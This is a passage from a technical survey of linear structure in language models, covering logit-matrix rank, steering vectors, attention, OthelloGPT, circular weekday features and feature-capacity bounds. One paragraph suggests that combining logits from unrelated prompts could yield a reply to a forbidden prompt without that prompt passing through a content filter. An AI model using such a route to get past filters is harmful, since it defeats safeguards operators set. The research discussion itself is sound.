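Each column has rank 1, as the formula requires, but the whole table has rank 3. With more prompts and questions, the table's rank can grow without limit while d stays at 1.

Relational linearity would prevent this. If every continuation c acted on the context vectors as an affine map, A_c f(s) + a_c, each entry would be a linear function of f(s) plus a constant for its column. The table would have rank at most d + 1, however many continuations it contained.

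The converse fails, because a low rank shows only that some short list of numbers summarises each prompt. That list doesn't have to be the model's context vector, which may lack information that matters only later in the continuation.

### Measuring the approximate rank

Golowich and colleagues took random passages from text and used half as prompts and half as continuations, with up to 10,000 of each. The full table would have about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Keeping 200 tokens, or a random 50, gave similar results. They tested a range of open models and text collections, and the main results are for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia text.

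No table had an exactly low rank, but the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most models and 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. When α is above ½, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum even in an infinitely large table, so the rank needed for a given accuracy stays bounded however large the table is. Below ½, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table's size.

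However, 0.536 is so close to the threshold that the fixed rank can be very large. If the pattern held exactly from the first singular value, about 30 components would account for half of the sum of squares in a table with 10,000 singular values, and about 2,600 would account for 90%. In an infinite table, the numbers would be about 9,000 and more than 40 trillion.

Squared error in the logits is also a poor measure of prediction quality. Golowich and colleagues therefore measured the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the best low-rank table they could compute. The divergence fell steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500, and the curve was nearly the same for tables that differed in size by a factor of 16. This is better evidence that a low-rank description remains useful for larger tables, although that conclusion still requires extrapolating to untested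 continuations.

The low rank comes from training and can't be explained by the output layer's formula. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo model has the same softmax layer and the same d, but its α was only about 0.374, and its KL divergence didn't follow a consistent curve as the table grew. The pattern appeared early in training, when the error of the low-rank approximation dropped sharply. The error then slowly rose again, for reasons that are still unknown.

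Golowich and colleagues also checked whether the relations between prompts depended on the continuations. They shuffled the tokens among all the continuations to produce nonsense and computed the table again. The weighted sums of prompts that nearly cancelled in one table mostly nearly cancelled in the other too, far more than for random subspaces. Different models shared many of these relations, which suggests that the relations come partly from the texts themselves.

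### Generating a reply from unrelated prompts

If one prompt's row of logits is approximately a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, the model's predictions for those other prompts should be enough to continue the first. For example, suppose the row for a story about a king is approximately the row for a story about a queen, plus the row for one about a man, minus the row for one about a woman. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the odds for the king story are approximately the odds for the queen story times those for the man story, divided by those for the woman story.

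| Odds | Queen | Man | Woman | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" against "she" | 1 : 9 | 9 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 9 : 1 |
| "crown" against "hat" | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 1 : 3 | 3 : 1 |

The combination gives a male pronoun and a crown, as we would expect for a king. The experiment used many more prompts, which had no obvious connection to the target. To choose each new token, Golowich and colleagues appended the text generated so far to each of these prompts, took the weighted sum of the resulting logits and sampled from its softmax.

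The experiment used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to generate five continuations of 15 tokens for each of 50 Wikipedia passages. In one version, the other prompts were also Wikipedia passages. In a harder version, both these prompts and the continuations used to find the weights were shuffled nonsense. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions, summed over the 15 tokens.

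| Method | Wikipedia prompts | Nonsense prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on many continuations | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Weights fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| The model with a five-token context | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier training checkpoint | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The second row is the most relevant comparison for softmax. Its weights reproduce the target's next-token logits and work well for the first token, but the errors are much larger afterwards. We should expect this if the output layer makes only next-token predictions linear, because many different weights can fit the next token, and most of them don't reflect any relation that holds over a longer continuation.

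The method still needs the target prompt at the start, since finding the weights requires the model's predictions for the target followed by each fitted continuation. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different, perhaps weaker model could supply the weights, but they didn't test this. If it worked, someone could get a reply to a forbidden prompt without passing that prompt through the filter meant to block it.

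### Models in which every token is a linear map

Exact low rank corresponds to a simple kind of language model. The model keeps a state x of d numbers, predicts the next token from softmax(Bx), and after each token z replaces x with A_z x, where A_z is a matrix specific to that token. Both B and the A_z may change with the position in the text. Golowich and colleagues call this a time-varying input-switched affine network, after a 2017 design by Foerster and others.

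Reading a continuation multiplies the state by one matrix after another. Every logit that follows is therefore a linear function of the original state, so the extended logit matrix has rank at most d. Golowich and colleagues prove the converse for texts of a fixed length, showing that any language model whose extended logit matrix has rank at most d at every position can be written in this form. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes the same condition in terms of d basis prompts, whose rows can be used to compute the row of any other prompt.

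This is relational linearity for every possible text, including texts that ask no question, but it applies to the state x and not necessarily to f(s). Such models can copy text and represent noisy parity, the problem of finding which bits in a string determine whether a sum is odd or even when the answers given are unreliable. Researchers believe noisy parity is hard to learn from examples, which would make these models hard to learn from text alone in the worst case. But an algorithm that can get the logits for any prompt it chooses can learn a close approximation of the model in time that grows polynomially with the vocabulary size, the text length and d.

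These theorems assume that the rank is exactly low. Real models have a long tail of small singular values, so the theorems describe an idealised version of these models.

### Classifying a text by completing it

Linear probes also work well on practical tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora explain this in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* by treating the task as sentence completion. One adds "This movie is" after a review and compares the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring".

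With two words, the log-odds identity gives a linear classifier. "Good" is more likely than "boring" exactly when f(s+q)·(g(good) − g(boring)) is positive. With many words, a natural score is the total probability of the positive words minus that of the negative ones. This score is linear in the probabilities but generally not in the context vector, so the many-word case needs a further argument.

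Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities has a loss of at most τ, with no weight larger than B in absolute value. They prove that for a model whose cross-entropy is within ε of the minimum, a linear classifier on the model's probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here γ measures how well the training text covers the texts in the task. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001. A good prompt can reduce B by making the informative words more probable, which lets the classifier use smaller weights.

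The bound is often too weak to guarantee anything. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the second term is about 4.5, while a classifier that scores every text zero has a hinge loss (a standard classification loss) of only 1. The bound is this weak because the proof allows all of the model's errors to fall on the task's texts. Saunshi and colleagues derive a better bound for cases where the errors are spread more evenly.

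For softmax models, they prove a similar result for the mean token vector m(f), the vector that dual steering moves. The result requires the classifier's weight for each word to be a linear function of that word's token vector. This assumption is reasonable if synonyms have similar token vectors, because synonyms should also get similar weights.

The last step goes from m(f) to f. If log Z is a quadratic function of the context vector f, then its gradient m(f) is an affine function of f, and any linear classifier on m(f) is also one on f. Log Z would be approximately quadratic if the token vectors were drawn from a normal distribution. In GPT-2, a quadratic function fitted log Z very well, but a close fit to a function doesn't guarantee a close fit to its gradient, and the best affine map from f to m(f) left 18% to 39% of the squared length of m(f) unexplained, depending on the dataset.

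Saunshi and colleagues tested the argument on a small GPT-2 model with film reviews (positive or negative) and news articles (four topics).

| Input to the linear classifier | Reviews | Reviews with prompt | News | News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context vector f | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Mean token vector m(f) | 83.3% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | 82.6% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 86.1% |

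The results for 30 words support the idea that these tasks amount to completing a sentence. But the context vector was more accurate than the mean token vector in every column, which the theory doesn't explain.

The sentence-completion argument applies most naturally to f(s+q), the vector after "This movie is", while a probe on the review alone uses f(s). Relational linearity would connect the two vectors. Leaving out the prompt lowered the context vector's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on reviews and 0.4 on news, so a linear probe could recover most of the answer without the prompt. Relational linearity would produce this result, but the result would also occur if a review's tone already affected which word was likely to come next.

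## Linear structure in the inner layers

The softmax formula describes only the vector just before the output layer, but most probing and steering happens further inside the model. Each of a language model's dozens of layers computes a new vector for every position in the text. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the proofs don't cover. Probes and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last layer. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer was best for a group of behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. The last layer is also where researchers have most often found concepts that aren't directions.

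Part of the reason may be that a middle layer can hold information that the next token doesn't depend on, such as whether a film review is positive when the next word is "the". This could explain why middle layers contain more information, but not why that information is represented linearly, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Adding to the residual stream

A transformer carries one vector per position, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added.

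It is tempting to conclude that a vector added in a middle layer simply carries through to the output. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that it doesn't, because the later layers compute their own additions from the changed stream. Suppose the stream is a single number h, and one later layer adds max(0, h) to it. Steering by 1 then has a different effect in each context:

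| h | Final value | Final value after steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

At the output layer, by contrast, the same step changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is also a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. Every network can therefore be written as such a sum, so having this form does not make a network linear.

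Calculus guarantees only that any smooth network responds almost linearly to a small enough step. The response can differ between contexts, so one direction may not work in all of them.

Additivity is more useful for tracing where information came from, because a linear probe's score on an inner vector is the sum of its scores on everything added so far. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used this to study how the Othello model mentioned earlier keeps track of empty squares. The first layer's attention supplies most of the information. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before that attention step and 98.9% of the time immediately after it.

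Hewitt accepts that steering often works and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that preserve the effect of added vectors in later layers. If so, steering works because of training, and researchers have to test whether it works in each case.

### Attention as a softmax over positions

Transformers also use softmax inside every layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which decide how much to read from each position. A head computes a query q from the vector at the current position and a key kⱼ from the vector at each position j it can read. The share of its attention that goes to position j is

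aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the positions i it can read. (Most models also divide the dot products by a constant.) This is the output layer's formula with the query as the context vector and the keys as the dual vectors. The log-ratio of the attention on two positions is therefore q·(kⱼ − kⱼ′), which is linear in the query.

The formula also allows the same changes of coordinates. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves all the attention shares unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that the function the model computes does not determine the angle between two keys. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function.

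Many models rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. This restricts the choice of Λ, but one can still stretch a pair of coordinates in the queries and shrink the same pair in the keys, so the angles between these vectors remain arbitrary. None of these operations change the vectors in the residual stream, so this symmetry doesn't rule out claims about angles between those vectors.

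The attention softmax gives much less reason to expect concept directions than the output softmax does. An attention head assigns weights to positions whose keys are different in every text, whereas the output layer uses a fixed vocabulary. The training data also contain the correct token for the output layer but no correct answer for an attention head. For these reasons, the arguments from independent attributes and from gradient descent don't apply directly. Moreover, the log-ratios are linear in the query only if the keys stay fixed, and steering the residual stream can change both the query and the keys.

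### Features that later layers read linearly

When its attention weights are held fixed, an attention head copies information between positions through a linear map. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature the model reads through such a map must occupy a subspace shared by all contexts, however the model is trained.

The theorem assumes that the feature has the same value in at least two different contexts, and that a fixed linear function of the map's output gives the feature's value in every context. Composing that function with the map gives a vector w whose dot product with the inner vector always equals the feature's value. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the difference between their inner vectors is therefore orthogonal to w.

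The theorem is true, but its premise already contains most of the conclusion, since a fixed linear function that reads a feature correctly in every context is a perfect linear probe. The theorem doesn't show that a model's features must be linearly readable, and the MLPs can use features that no linear function can read.

The proof also doesn't identify the direction in which the model stores the feature. It splits each inner vector into a relevant part and a part orthogonal to w, but this split is not unique, contrary to the claim in the proof. If w is (1, 0) and the inner vector is (3, 5), the relevant part could be (3, 0), (3, 5) or (3, −7), since all three have the same dot product with w. Choosing one requires an inner product, as does turning a probe into a steering vector.

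Saurez and colleagues tested the role of linear maps by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, the MLP was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same vectors was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in circular patterns, and the probe succeeded. So a model with a nonlinear output layer can learn linear structure but doesn't have to. This is a problem for extending the argument to inner layers, because their representations are also inputs to MLPs.

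They also claim that a word's vector gives the direction of the feature the word names. To test this, they classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing them with the vectors for words such as "France". With no further training, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B was right for 84% of animal descriptions (six classes), 83% of countries (five classes) and 52% of emotions (six classes). The best head in GPT-2 Small was right for only 25%, 38% and 17%, compared with 17%, 20% and 17% for guessing. GPT-2 Small has the same kinds of linear maps, so the difference suggests that the directions depend on what a model has learned as well as on its architecture.

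### The Othello board

OthelloGPT is good evidence that inner layers can linearly represent things the model never outputs. It is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. Its 60 tokens are the squares on which a player can place a disc, and its input never includes the state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the board state from the model's inner vectors, but linear probes did poorly.

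Linear probes succeeded once Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the share of squares that each probe classified correctly in 1,000 new games. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white or empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
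| Nonlinear, black or white or empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear, mine or yours or empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gets 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colour learned rather little. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours" and finds that the linear probe works even in a one-layer model.

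The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can succeed. Let s be +1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when s·t is +1. No linear function of s and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the model stores both numbers as directions. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on which player owns each disc, not on its colour.

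The model uses these directions to predict moves. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. There were 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 without the added vector and 0.12 for an earlier, more complicated method of editing the board. The board doesn't fully explain the predictions, however, because in the second half of the game the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the complete board right.

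### Circles and planes

No single direction can represent the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each inner vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and found groups in which the days and the months formed circles.

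They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

To test whether the larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues moved the circular part of an inner vector to the position for another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

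A circle lies in a plane, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional linear subspace. (If the circle's plane doesn't pass through the origin, subtracting the average vector moves it there.) Two linear functions read off the two coordinates, and adding a vector in the plane moves one day to another. One coordinate isn't enough. If Monday is at 1 on a line through the centre of the circle, the days have these coordinates along it:

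| Days | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A probe along this line can't tell Tuesday from Sunday. Another line could separate all seven days, but it would have two ends, and the week is a cycle. Circles are therefore evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they fit the broader claim that features occupy linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues accept this reading of their result. A change of coordinates can turn the circle into an ellipse, but the days will still lie in a plane.

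Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This would make sense if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, after testing Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Their main results are for Llama.

They drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days and steered along it at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. A smooth change from steering at a late layer is weak evidence of a continuous concept, because late vectors affect the logits fairly directly.

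The time of day moved the vectors around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same distance outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but mostly outside that plane.

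When a sentence became less definite about which of two days it meant, the vector mostly moved towards the centre along the line for one of them, so uncertain sentences didn't fill the gaps between the days either. When the sentence was evenly split between the two days, the vector was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite.

In ordinary web text, the vectors for a given day were widely scattered. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle. The preceding text therefore mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector. Independent attributes would produce this additive pattern at the output layer, but the softmax formula doesn't imply that it should appear inside the model, as it does here.

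Weekdays may be unusually favourable to this view because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested continuous concepts such as colour. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why models respond less to small changes near the vectors that occur in ordinary text, which limits what the steps in the steering experiment can show.

### Concentric codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a representation that linear subspaces can't capture. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The network has to store the whole sequence in one vector before it starts repeating the symbols.

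The smallest networks did this by giving each position its own scale. Similarly, suppose we store the digits 3 and 7 as the number 3.7. To recover the 7, we first have to identify the 3 and subtract it, and no linear function of 3.7 does that for every pair of digits. Csordás and colleagues compare the layers to those of an onion.

They tested the idea by changing stored symbols and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. In one version, each position had its own linear subspace, and they replaced the part of the vector in that subspace. In the other, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new symbol's vector, both multiplied by the scale for that position.

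| Units in the network | Separate subspaces | Different scales |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 256 units mostly stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in linear subspaces (97%), and only the larger networks stored each symbol in its own subspace. All of them end with a softmax over linear scores, so this output doesn't guarantee a separate subspace for each symbol. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough capacity.

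### How many features fit into d dimensions

The onion code stores a vector that is roughly a sum, with one term for each symbol in its position, so a single addition can swap a symbol. The code is unusual because a linear probe can't recover the symbols, even though they are written linearly.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the inner vector is a sum of fixed vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of feature i. They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the inner vector is within a tolerance ε of zᵢ.

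Suppose there are m possible features with strengths between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are active in any text. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions d the model needs. If it stores features linearly but can use any method to read them, a classical result shows that d of order k·log(m/k) is enough. For linear reading, they prove that

- d of order k²·log m is enough
- d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), provided that m is large enough for the chosen k and ε.

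The table evaluates these expressions for a million features. They leave out constants, which for linear reading depend on ε, so only the growth from one row to the next is meaningful.

| Active features k | Enough for any reading method | Needed for linear reading | Enough for linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

For both kinds of reading, d grows only with the logarithm of m, so a model can store far more features than it has dimensions. But having many features active at once requires many more dimensions if the reading has to be linear.

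The upper bound for linear reading comes from giving each feature a random vector of length 1 and using the same vector as its probe. An active feature changes the output of another feature's probe by the dot product of their vectors. If all these dot products are below ε/k, the k active features together cause an error of less than ε. The largest dot product among m random vectors is of order √(log m/d), so d of order k²·log m/ε² is enough.

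The lower bound has to allow for probes that differ from the storage vectors. Garg and colleagues arrange the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ in a matrix of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the probes to work. If the rank is too low, the off-diagonal entries can't all be tiny, and the same is true for every large enough subset of the features. Many pairs must therefore interfere, and a counting argument shows that some probe gets noticeable interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the probe's output in the same direction, so a text with those k features active produces too large an error.

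The lower bound still applies, with small changes, if each feature is either present or absent and the probe only has to tell which. So giving the probe a threshold and a nonlinear activation function, like those of a single MLP neuron, doesn't greatly increase the number of features a model can store. Elhage and colleagues argued that inner layers should store features linearly so that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. Garg and colleagues show that storing features linearly isn't enough for that, and that making them readable can take many more dimensions. A shortage of dimensions may also help explain why the small GRUs used an onion code, although the theorem doesn't cover their task.

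These bounds only weakly constrain the angles between features. A probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the storage vectors of other features, but the storage vectors can be strongly correlated with one another. For example, if "cat" has the storage vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features perfectly, even though the storage vectors are only 45 degrees apart.
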